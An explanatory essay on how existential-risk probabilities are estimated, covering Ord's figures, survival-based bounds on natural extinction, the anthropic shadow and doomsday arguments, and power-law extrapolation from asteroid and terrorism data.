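# Can Existential Risk Be Quantified? How the Estimates Are Made and Why They Are Hard to Test

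## What an estimate of existential risk claims, and what testing it would require

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and existential risk is the chance that one occurs. Commonly discussed hazards include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, but researchers regularly publish estimates of how likely one is. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 of these estimates across 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*.

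In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate, a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Other estimates differ greatly from his. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, published a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100 was 5%. When the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median dropped to 1 in 15 million, as the blogger titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade, according to Financial Express'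 *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

This spread arises partly because estimators disagree about the world and partly because they are answering different questions. Differences due to the questions have to be removed before the estimates can be compared.

### What the number refers to

Ord counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that people may survive and recover from. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord calls Covid-19 the biggest global disaster since the Second World War but says it was not an existential risk.

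Reports of Ord's one-in-six estimate tend to lose this distinction. A 2023 news article was headlined *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, although its opening lines use Ord's own term, existential catastrophe. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Wiblin introduced the table behind the figure as a list of chances of human extinction. On another podcast, The Generalist, the figure was given as the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe.

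Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute explains why this matters in GCRI's summary of his paper *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). Every study sets some minimum severity, and the probability of existential catastrophe is the probability that an event exceeds that minimum. Some studies set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, others at extinction. An estimate for nuclear war is therefore a product of two probabilities:

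P(existential catastrophe from nuclear war) = P(nuclear war) × P(harm reaches the minimum severity, given nuclear war)

Suppose, with invented figures, that two analysts both put the chance of a nuclear war this century at 20%. Both give such a war a 10% chance of ending civilisation and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The analyst who counts collapse as an existential catastrophe publishes 2%, and the one who counts only extinction publishes 0.02%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100 because they use different definitions, even though they agree on all the probabilities.

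Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe as a whole over the same period. But someone who gives extinction a low probability could still give unrecoverable collapse a high or low one.

Definitions of extinction differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) requires that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remain. Cribb (2026) reports in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* that the Lancet Commission on global threats to health used a threshold of fewer than 5,000 people alive when it considered nuclear war and the famine after it. Looser wording is also common. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) takes the phrase in his title from the current debate and asks what could possibly be *similarly* bad to extinction.

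Besides the endpoint, a complete estimate has to state its period, its cause and the amount of protective effort that it assumes.

A risk estimate depends heavily on the period it covers. If Ord's one in six were spread evenly over a hundred years, each decade would carry a risk of about 1.8%. Hubinger's figure for a single decade is more than five times that, though it covers only one cause and a narrower endpoint. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to about 65% over a century. Neither man claims that the risk is spread evenly. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not really think his two largest named risks, AI and engineered pandemics, could strike in the following year.

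Unaligned AI and engineered pandemics account for most of the risk in Ord's table. He gives them 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, against 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcanic eruption and 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet. "Unaligned AI", the largest entry, is also the hardest to define. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, could not tell whether it covers only systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems that obey a malicious owner or make a catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions. If one forecaster counts only the first kind and another counts all three, their estimates could differ widely even if they agree on how likely each scenario is.

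An estimate also depends on what it assumes people will do about the danger. Ord's one in six already allows for the protective measures that he expects governments and others to take. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure would be about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks. Beard and colleagues instead read estimates as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people keep working to reduce risk about as hard as they do now. They suspect that this assumption generally overstates the danger. Ord objects that business as usual is hard to define, because it could mean the same level of effort or the same trend in effort.

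The same author therefore gives two estimates for the same endpoint and period, one twice the other. The assumption can also mislead people who use the estimates. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Citing their low estimates as a reason not to regulate is circular, because the forecasters arrived at those estimates by expecting regulation.

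### Frequency and credence

Even a fully specified estimate can be either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is how often an event occurs in a series of comparable cases, such as the number of house fires per thousand houses per year. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Beard and colleagues note that credences dominate the study of existential risk, though frequencies are more common in some areas, especially public health.

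The asteroid estimate combines a frequency with a judgment. Astronomers put the chance of a strike by an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, which is close to a pure frequency. For the next hundred years the chance is at most a hundredth of that, because they have found what they believe are all four such asteroids near Earth's orbit and plotted their paths. But someone still has to judge whether enough people would survive the aftermath of a strike to avoid an existential catastrophe, and there is no record of such an asteroid hitting a civilisation. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this uncertainty enters all his figures, "even something as well characterized as asteroid risk."

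We cannot calculate a frequency for an existential catastrophe as a whole, because we have no series of repeated cases to count. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once", and this century, too, will happen only once. One can always assemble a reference class, a set of supposedly similar cases such as all past centuries or all mammal species. But choosing the class requires judging which similarities matter, and different choices give different frequencies. A probability for the single event is therefore somebody's credence, which may be based partly on a frequency.

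A credence is still open to argument. Its holder should give reasons for it, and others can challenge those reasons or bring new evidence. Beard and colleagues point out that evidence usually outweighs a bad starting guess, but there is so little evidence about existential risk that the starting guess keeps most of its influence.

A theoretical estimate can look the same as one based on data. The Lancet Commission estimated that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life worldwide by 2100, roughly the loss it expects from obesity. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* explains that the obesity figure draws on data from every country. The AI figure is theoretical, because no malicious AI event of global magnitude has occurred.

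### What surviving the century would show

If the estimates are credences, the natural test is to see which of them the evidence favours. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives it a simple role:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 100 changes minds. A ratio close to 1 leaves everybody roughly where they were.

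Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction this century at 1 in 6, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and humanity survives. The first person gave survival a probability of 0.833 and the second 0.999, so the likelihood ratio is 0.999 / 0.833, or about 1.2 in favour of the lower estimate. After waiting more than seventy years, an observer who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would be only about 55% confident in the lower one.

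Extinction would be far stronger evidence, but nobody would be left to record it. The two people gave it probabilities of 0.167 and 0.001, so it would favour the higher estimate by a factor of about 167.

Survival is even weaker evidence for distinguishing between smaller risks. A century of survival favors an estimate of 1 in a million over one of 1 in 1,000 by a likelihood ratio of only 1.001. More centuries of survival would help if the risk per century stayed constant. After 17 centuries, the ratio favoring 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 6 would pass 20. But Ord expects the present period of high risk to last a handful of centuries at most, because he thinks humanity will either bring the risk down or succumb to it.

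The example makes testing look easier than it is, because extinction is comparatively easy to observe. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies of it. With climate change, that could be the year warming passes the point of no return, so people could be alive and well in 2100 even though the catastrophe had already happened. Collapse poses a similar problem. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery will never come, so the survivors could not tell a permanent collapse from a long one.

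An estimate may also change the risk. Suppose that a figure of 1 in 6 alarms governments so much that they cut the danger to 1 in 100. If humanity then survives to 2100, its survival will be weak evidence against the original estimate, even though that estimate may have helped to bring it about. Ord tries to avoid this problem by including the expected response in his number, but he then has to predict how people will react to books like his own. Warnings can also increase the danger. Wiblin and colleagues cite an example from *The Precipice*, in which a treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme to develop them in the Second World War, on the reasoning that if other powers wanted to outlaw these weapons, they must be worth having.

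For the same reason, a falling estimate does not show that the earlier one was mistaken. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord compares two pieces of good news about climate change. Emissions are running below the worst projections, partly because people acted, so the risk itself fell. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Here scientists learned that the worst cases had always been less likely than they thought. Only the second kind of revision implies that the older estimate was too high, and a lower published number does not by itself show which kind occurred.

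### What it would mean to settle the matter

People who ask whether anyone can settle the argument over existential risk may have quite different things in mind.

They may want an outcome test, which involves waiting to see whether the event happens and then comparing whose probabilities did better. Weather forecasters face this test daily. For existential risk, the best available result is the ratio of 1.2. A commenter on MichaelA's post says that Ord's table has too few events, most of them too unlikely and too distant, to check his calibration, which is how closely his stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. One could check his calibration on other events and hope that his skill carries over, but whether it would is a separate empirical question.

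Some people may hope for convergence, in which informed people see one another's evidence and arguments and end up close to the same number. Convergence can be observed without a catastrophe, but it has not happened so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The Lancet Commission's forecasters also diverged widely on AI. Agreement would be welcome, but the agreed number could still be wrong. In an example from titotal, a prominent thinker writes 5% in a report on some new danger. Others anchor on the figure or defer to its author, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position. If the first report had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position.

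An estimate may need only enough precision for a particular decision. In GCRI's summary, Baum argues that quantifying a risk is important only when the number affects what somebody does. An action that lowers the risk and has no downside is worth taking whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 1,000, so people who hold those two estimates can take it without resolving their disagreement. The disagreement starts to matter when protection costs money. For example, a government might be willing to pay for a measure that halves the risk only if it removes at least one percentage point. The government should then pay if the risk is 1 in 6, where the measure removes about eight points, or 1 in 20, where it removes two and a half, but not if the risk is 1 in 1,000, where it removes a twentieth of a point.

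## What humanity's survival so far can show

*Homo sapiens* has survived for about two thousand centuries, which is long enough to rule out some estimates of existential risk. Surviving one more century would barely help anyone choose between a high and a low estimate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the long record to estimate an upper bound on the chance that natural causes kill everyone. The true risk probably does not exceed that bound, but the bound gives no information about how far below it the risk lies.

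The method covers all natural causes at once. Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards requires a good estimate for each, and may leave out hazards that nobody has discovered. Our ancestors faced the undiscovered hazards too, so their survival is evidence about all of them.

### The bound from 200,000 years

Suppose that extinction has the same probability every year, and call the annual rate μ. The chance that a species survives for t years is then

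e^(−μt)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose this formula because fossil studies suggest that a constant extinction rate fits many groups of species fairly well. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. At a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, it is 99.8%. Humanity's survival therefore favours the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of almost 500 million to one.

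To get a bound, one picks a likelihood ratio and solves for the extinction rate, μ. Surviving t years is ten times less probable than under a near-zero rate when e^(−μt) = 1/10, which gives μ = 2.3/t. With t = 200,000, that is an annual risk of about 1 in 87,000. A ratio of a million gives μ = 13.8/t, or about 1 in 14,000. A longer record lowers both bounds in proportion, so they depend on when the human record begins.

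| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk that makes survival 10 times less probable | Annual risk that makes survival a million times less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

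A likelihood ratio of ten is modest evidence. Someone who first thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year was ten times as probable as a near-zero rate would, after learning that humanity has survived for 200,000 years, think the two equally probable. For a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the ratio is about a million, which would outweigh almost any starting belief, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the true natural risk is lower than that.

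The 2-million-year record gives the lowest bounds, but they apply to us only if our species faces the same rate of extinction as the whole line of descent that survived that period. Several species of *Homo* died out during that time, including *Homo habilis*, which lasted about 700,000 years, and *Homo erectus*, which lasted more than 1.7 million.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds against other data. Fossil estimates of the mammalian extinction rate run as high as 1.8 per million species per year, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a given species. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. Mass extinctions, counting the five major ones and 13 lesser ones, have occurred about once every 30 million years. Large asteroid impacts and other known hazards also have rates below the bound, except for smaller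 supervolcanic eruptions, which humans have survived. These findings are all consistent with the bounds based on 200,000 years of survival. The highest mammalian rate is slightly higher than the bound of 1 in 870,000 based on the genus *Homo*, which is another reason to give that figure less weight.

These bounds cover only extinction. If a disaster 100,000 years ago had killed 99% of people and the rest had recovered, humanity would still count as having survived. The record also doesn't show how often civilisations collapse beyond recovery, because for most of the 200,000 years there were no civilisations. The existential risk even from natural hazards could therefore be higher than the bound.

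### The years since 1945

The bound covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined. For a human-made risk, the record has to start when the risk did. Nuclear weapons did not exist before 1945, so humanity's survival before then is not evidence about the risk from nuclear war.

The formula used by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can also be applied to the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, although they do not calculate a bound for the nuclear age. If the extinction risk were about 2.8% a year, surviving those years would be one-tenth as likely as if the risk were near zero. The same one-tenth standard gives their figure of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural risks. By that standard, the record since 1945 is compatible with a 94% chance of extinction over a century.

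It is also compatible with almost no risk, and it hardly counts against Ord's one in six per century.

Newer hazards have even shorter records. Surviving ten years of exposure to a technology gives an upper bound of about 20% on the annual risk, and a technology that does not exist yet has no record. The two largest risks in Ord's table, unaligned AI and engineered pandemics, mostly concern systems and pathogens that nobody had built when he wrote.

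The long record before 1945 puts no useful limit on the risk since then. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how to extend the formula to a rate that varies, but the extended formula limits only the average rate over the whole period. The years since 1945 make up 0.04% of the 200,000 years. If the risk had risen a hundredfold in 1945 and stayed there, the average would be only about 4% higher.

Some hazards are partly natural and partly human-made. Modern travel can spread a natural disease further, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound can still help test estimates of these risks. For example, anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year has to explain how modern conditions raised the risk at least 14 times, or 870 times on the tightest bound.

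Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they need other evidence for this. They take President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even", and suppose that 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would cause extinction. Multiplying the two gives a risk of at least 1 in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. They acknowledge that this comparison relies far more on speculation than the bound does.

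### The anthropic shadow

A more radical objection, which applies even to the natural bound, is that anyone estimating extinction rates will find an unbroken record of human survival, whatever the true rate. If everyone had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to make the estimate. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that can arise because people can observe only histories that allow observers to exist.

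The anthropic shadow is the supposed gap in the historical record where catastrophes would have left no one to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this gap makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes.

They illustrate it with a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and a 90% chance of killing everyone. If 1,000 planets had people on them, 500 would have the eruption within a million years, and people would survive it on 50. That would leave 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, had an eruption in their past. People on those 550 planets who took that frequency as the risk of an eruption would estimate it at 9% instead of 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5.

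If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the general factor is

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

This grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

The shadow would mainly affect estimates that depend on traces left on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit Earth in the last million years, no one would be here to find the crater. Astronomers can reduce the problem by counting the asteroids they see through telescopes and the stars that explode in other galaxies, because neither count depends on what has happened to Earth.

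### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure how much this objection weakens their bound. They assume that after *Homo sapiens* appeared, it had to reach a further stage, which they call observerhood, before anyone could ask about extinction rates. This stage might be language, writing, science or whatever else enables a species to date its own fossils. If reaching it takes a long time, every species that asks about extinction rates will already have survived a long time. The researchers therefore ask how probable a 200,000-year survival record is at each extinction rate, *given that* the species became an observer before it died out.

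The answer depends on how observerhood arises, and they try four models. It could be a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible, with the same probability every year. Its probability could instead rise over time, perhaps because populations grow. It could also require several chance events in sequence, or take a fixed number of years with no chance involved.

In the model with a single event of constant probability, the correction is small. Even if the event's expected waiting time is billions of years, the 1 in 87,000 bound rises only to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 bound to about 1 in 12,000. In this limit the likelihood is (1 + μt)e^(−μt) instead of e^(−μt), and the factor 1 + μt grows much too slowly to offset the exponential decay.

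Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and would take a million years on average to become observers if they survived. Nearly all would die out first. The few that become observers do so early, after about 1,000 years on average, so they look back on a short record. A species that looks back on 200,000 years can therefore still conclude that its extinction rate is low.

If the waiting time is fixed, so that becoming an observer takes exactly τ years and cannot happen earlier, the likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)), and only the years after τ count as evidence. With τ at 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of evidence remain and the bound rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200, while with τ at the full 200,000 years there is no bound.

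The two other models come close to this result if the probability rises steeply enough or if there are enough steps. With only two steps, the bias is limited. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, a 200,000-year record would be typical only if observerhood required about 16 steps, and the chance of completing them within 10,000 years would be less than one in a trillion.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that degree of certainty implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has less than a 1 in 200 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who believes humanity was that lucky has to explain why a species could not, with similar luck, develop science in its first 10,000 years. The researchers also point to artwork and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and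 western Asia. This suggests the timing of human development could have varied a good deal, though making early artwork took far less knowledge than dating fossils does.

### Thomas's case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that no correction is necessary. Thomas starts from the standard view that people's beliefs should depend on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself whether they could easily have had different evidence.

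In his example, a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so her catch normally gives her little or no evidence about smaller fish. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one.

Survivors could not have found an eruption in their past that wiped out humanity. But humanity's survival over so many generations is itself evidence that such eruptions are rare.

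Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but denies that it shows how far survivors underestimate the risk. The calculation starts with a risk of 50% and works out the record that survivors should expect, whereas someone estimating the risk has to infer it from the record.

Suppose people have survived eleven periods, one of which had an eruption, and that they have a 10% chance of surviving any eruption. They want to compare two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 and that it is 1 in 11.

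- Surviving all eleven periods has a probability of about 0.14% at the higher risk and 39% at the lower. This favours the lower risk by about 280 to one.
- If people do survive, the probability that they find exactly one eruption is about 39% at the higher risk and 10% at the lower. This favours the higher risk by about four to one.

The shadow argument uses only the comparison among survivors. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower risk by about 72 to one, exactly as much as one head in eleven tosses favours a coin with a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin. Once people know how many eruptions occurred, the chance that they survived them all depends on how deadly eruptions are, not on how common they are.

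Thomas also considers whether survivors should reason differently because their own existence was at stake. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill knows Earth's history and could have discovered that everyone there had died, so no selection effect distorts her estimate. Jack can know just as much about that history. They then differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill", which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. Thomas concludes that they should give the same estimate.

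The same reasoning removes the corrections in all four models of observerhood. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans became observers, and ask what their long survival record adds. But if becoming an observer takes a long time, a species must first survive that long, and its survival is evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes this evidence, the likelihood becomes e^(−μt) multiplied by the probability that a surviving species would have become an observer by now. That probability is the same at every extinction rate, so it doesn't affect how the rates compare. The bound returns to 1 in 87,000, even if becoming an observer takes a fixed time.

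The argument persuaded several readers. Rose (2024) opened a discussion of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, where Will Howard objected by describing a game. A player draws balls from a jar, puts each one back, and loses on drawing a red one. A player who survives a set number of rounds can either draw once more or accept a 10% chance of losing. Everyone who gets this choice has seen no red balls, so if the number of rounds is large, they will all choose to draw again, even if a fifth of the balls in their jar are red.

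Howard later withdrew the objection. Players whose jars contain many red balls rarely last long enough to get the choice, so after many rounds most of the remaining players have fairly safe jars. He simulated the game and found that ordinary Bayesian updating gave the best strategy in the cases he tried, though he had not proved that it always would.

Other inhabited planets raise a harder problem. If there are enough of them, some will have long survival records at any extinction rate, so it is unsurprising that *someone* looks back on a long record. In a 2022 forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford found that this idea could support the anthropic shadow argument only with a very specific reference class, the group of observers from which people regard themselves as a random pick.

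In Rose's discussion, Lukas Finnveden suggested that the class of people living at the same stage of their civilisation's development would probably work. Everyone in that class has a survival record of the same length, so a long record is no evidence of a low extinction rate. But Finnveden thought this class was a strange choice and found no argument for it in the 2010 paper.

More familiar rules for reasoning about one's place among observers produce almost no anthropic shadow. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers in their reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they also give more weight to possible worlds with more observers. Another commenter, Trammell, applied both to a world that lasts at most two years, where the annual risk is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. Under either assumption, people who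 reach the second year should lower their credence in the higher risk from 50% to 36%. Finnveden added a second planet and got 38.5% under self-sampling and 35.7% under self-indication. A complete shadow would have kept the credence at 50%.

For natural extinction, the dispute has limited practical importance. Thomas leaves the bound unchanged, and the single-event model loosens it by less than a factor of two. A fixed waiting time could remove the bound, but the extinction rates of other mammals would still suggest a low risk, and that evidence does not depend on human survival. Thomas also raises an older estimate of the minimum average wait for a planet-destroying event from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. People have used such estimates in debates about particle colliders.

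The dispute matters even less for risks that began in 1945. Without a correction for the anthropic shadow, humanity's survival since then is consistent with a risk as high as 94% per century, and the correction could only raise that limit.

### The doomsday argument

Some philosophers and scientists have used the self-sampling assumption to estimate extinction risk without any information about hazards. The doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed, begins with birth rank, a person's position in the order of all human births.

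Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, gives an example with round figures. A person alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human to be born. Suppose the total number of humans who ever live will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion. A person picked at random from all humans has a 1 in 100 billion chance of holding that exact place in the birth order if the total is small, and a 1 in 100 trillion chance if it is large. The likelihood ratio therefore favours the small total by 1,000 to one. Someone who initially gave the small total a 5% chance should now give it about 98%.

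At roughly 130 million births a year, the remaining 40 billion people in the smaller total would all be born within about 300 years. The argument therefore raises the probability that humanity ends within three centuries from 5% to near certainty, without using any evidence about weapons or diseases.

The self-indication assumption cancels this result. The larger total includes 1,000 times as many observers, so the assumption multiplies its starting odds by 1,000, and the chance of the smaller total returns to 5%. But the assumption also has odd consequences. Mogensen retells Bostrom's story of a philosopher who advises physicists not to bother with an experiment that would decide between two theories. One theory implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, so the philosopher considers it a trillion times more probable.

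Mogensen rejects the argument from birth rank but defends a version based on importance. Suppose humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be safe for a very long time if it survives. People alive now can then affect whether all later generations exist. If those generations do exist, people today are probably among the most important 0.01% of everyone who ever lives. If humanity dies out soon, they are only in the top 10% or so, which seems less surprising. With the same starting figures, this again raises the chance of extinction in the next few centuries from 5% to 98%. One can avoid this conclusion by becoming much less confident that people today can affect the distant future.

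Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, offers a version of the birth-rank argument that he says gives the same answer under self-sampling and self-indication. He treats humanity as one of many populations on different planets, and assumes a particular mathematical form for how their sizes vary. The probability that humanity will total N people is then proportional to 1/N², for any N above the number born so far. If r people have been born and the next period brings b more births, the chance that humanity ends in that period is

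b / (r + b)

Simpson puts the risk at about 0.2% a year for the coming century, which adds up to roughly 18%. This is close to Ord's one in six, but Simpson uses none of the evidence about particular hazards that Ord considers.

Simpson's formula gives a 40% chance that humanity ends before the 40 billion births in Mogensen's example have occurred, compared with 98% under self-sampling and 5% under self-indication. If the formula counts years instead of births, and humanity has existed for 200,000 years, it gives only a 0.15% chance that humanity ends in the next 300 years.

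People also disagree about the choice of reference class, the group of people counted. Someone who counted only people born since the invention of nuclear weapons would have a much lower birth rank and would expect a much earlier end. Simpson objects that people should not choose a recent landmark after the fact, because they know about past turning points but not future ones. Bostrom considers the argument's dependence on the reference class a serious flaw. Mogensen finds this objection unconvincing, because any reasoning from frequencies requires choosing a reference class. More data on asteroids, weapons or pathogens would not settle the disagreement, because none of these calculations uses such data.

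## Extrapolating from smaller disasters to extinction

Extrapolation starts from data about particular hazards, unlike the doomsday argument. Asteroid impacts, epidemics and terrorist attacks vary in size, and the small ones are common enough to count. Researchers fit a curve relating size to frequency, then extend it to sizes nobody has seen. Beard and colleagues found versions of this method in studies of asteroids, supervolcanic eruptions, solar storms, influenza and biological weapons.

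### Power laws

The usual curve is a power law, in which the frequency of an event falls as a fixed power of its size. If x_min is the smallest size at which the pattern holds, the chance that an event above that size reaches at least size x is

(x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

If the exponent α is 2, events at least ten times as large are ten times as rare. If α is 2.4, they are 25 times as rare, and if α is 3, they are 100 times as rare. The same ratio applies at every size, so the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales and is easy to extend to larger events.

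Very large events are much more common under a power law than under the bell curve that describes human height. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) illustrate this in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with roughly the real average. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

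A small error in the exponent matters more the further the estimate is extrapolated, because its effect compounds with each tenfold increase in deaths. Exponents of 2.4 and 2.5 give estimates that differ by only 26% after one tenfold increase. After nine, which is roughly the range from an attack that kills ten people to one that kills everybody, the estimates differ by a factor of about eight. Exponents of 2.0 and 2.4 give estimates that differ by a factor of about 4,000 over the same range.

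### Asteroids

Extrapolation works best for asteroids. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects numerical estimates for AI but accepts them for asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy. They can also estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Large impacts obey the same physical laws as small ones, and human decisions don't change the pattern.

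Astronomers can also estimate the risk from a list of tracked objects instead of an extrapolated rate, as they have done for asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. NASA counts 874 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across and estimates that about 50 remain to be found. If none of the 874 is on course to hit Earth in the next century, the risk from asteroids of that size comes only from the 50 undiscovered ones, and is about a twentieth of what the long-run impact rate would suggest.

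The search is much less complete for smaller asteroids. NASA has found 11,373 that are more than 140 metres across, out of an estimated 25,000. Kelly Fast, its planetary defence officer, gave a similar total in February 2026 and said that the agency had located about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026). The European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* puts the share at about 30% for those between about 100 and 300 metres. Asteroids in that range could devastate a region, but the larger ones that could threaten humanity as a whole are the easiest to see.

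ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* reports 42,832 known near-Earth asteroids, of which 2,195 had some chance, usually tiny, of hitting Earth. That chance mostly reflects uncertainty about an asteroid's exact orbit, so further observation can remove it. Astronomers once thought that the asteroid Apophis might hit Earth in 2068, but radar measurements in March 2021 ruled that out, along with every other remaining scenario in which it would hit Earth. ESA's *Newsletter April 2026* reports that observations with the James Webb Space Telescope likewise ruled out a collision between the asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Moon in 2032.

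It was possible to find out without waiting until 2068 or 2032. No similar early check exists for pandemics and wars, because the pathogen or crisis that might cause the catastrophe may not exist yet.

### Terrorism

titotal chose terrorism to show how little even good data can establish about extinction. His dataset of more than 13,000 attacks appears to be the one that Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. It covers 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007.

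Clauset and Woodard studied a disaster far smaller than extinction, the attacks of 11 September 2001. They asked whether 9/11 was a freak event or one that people should have expected from the record of smaller attacks. The attacks killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next largest attack in the data, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq.

They removed 9/11 from the data and fitted a power law to the attacks that killed at least ten people. Its exponent was 2.4, give or take 0.1. To allow for the uncertainty in that figure, they used the bootstrap. They drew a new sample of attacks at random from the record, allowing repeats, refitted the curve, and did this 10,000 times. On average, the fitted curves gave a 30% chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 over the 40 years, with a 90% interval from 20% to 40%.

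Two other curves that bend downwards at large sizes, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, gave 11% and 19%. The data could not show which of the three curves was right, but all three imply that 9/11 was not a freak event, which is a success for extrapolation.

The method has problems even when extrapolating only as far as a 9/11-sized event. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested it in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. They generated artificial data from curves they had chosen, so they knew the true probability of such an event, and then ran Clauset and Woodard's code on the data. A 90% interval should contain the true probability 90% of the time. The intervals came close to this in four of the six set-ups, but in the other two they contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

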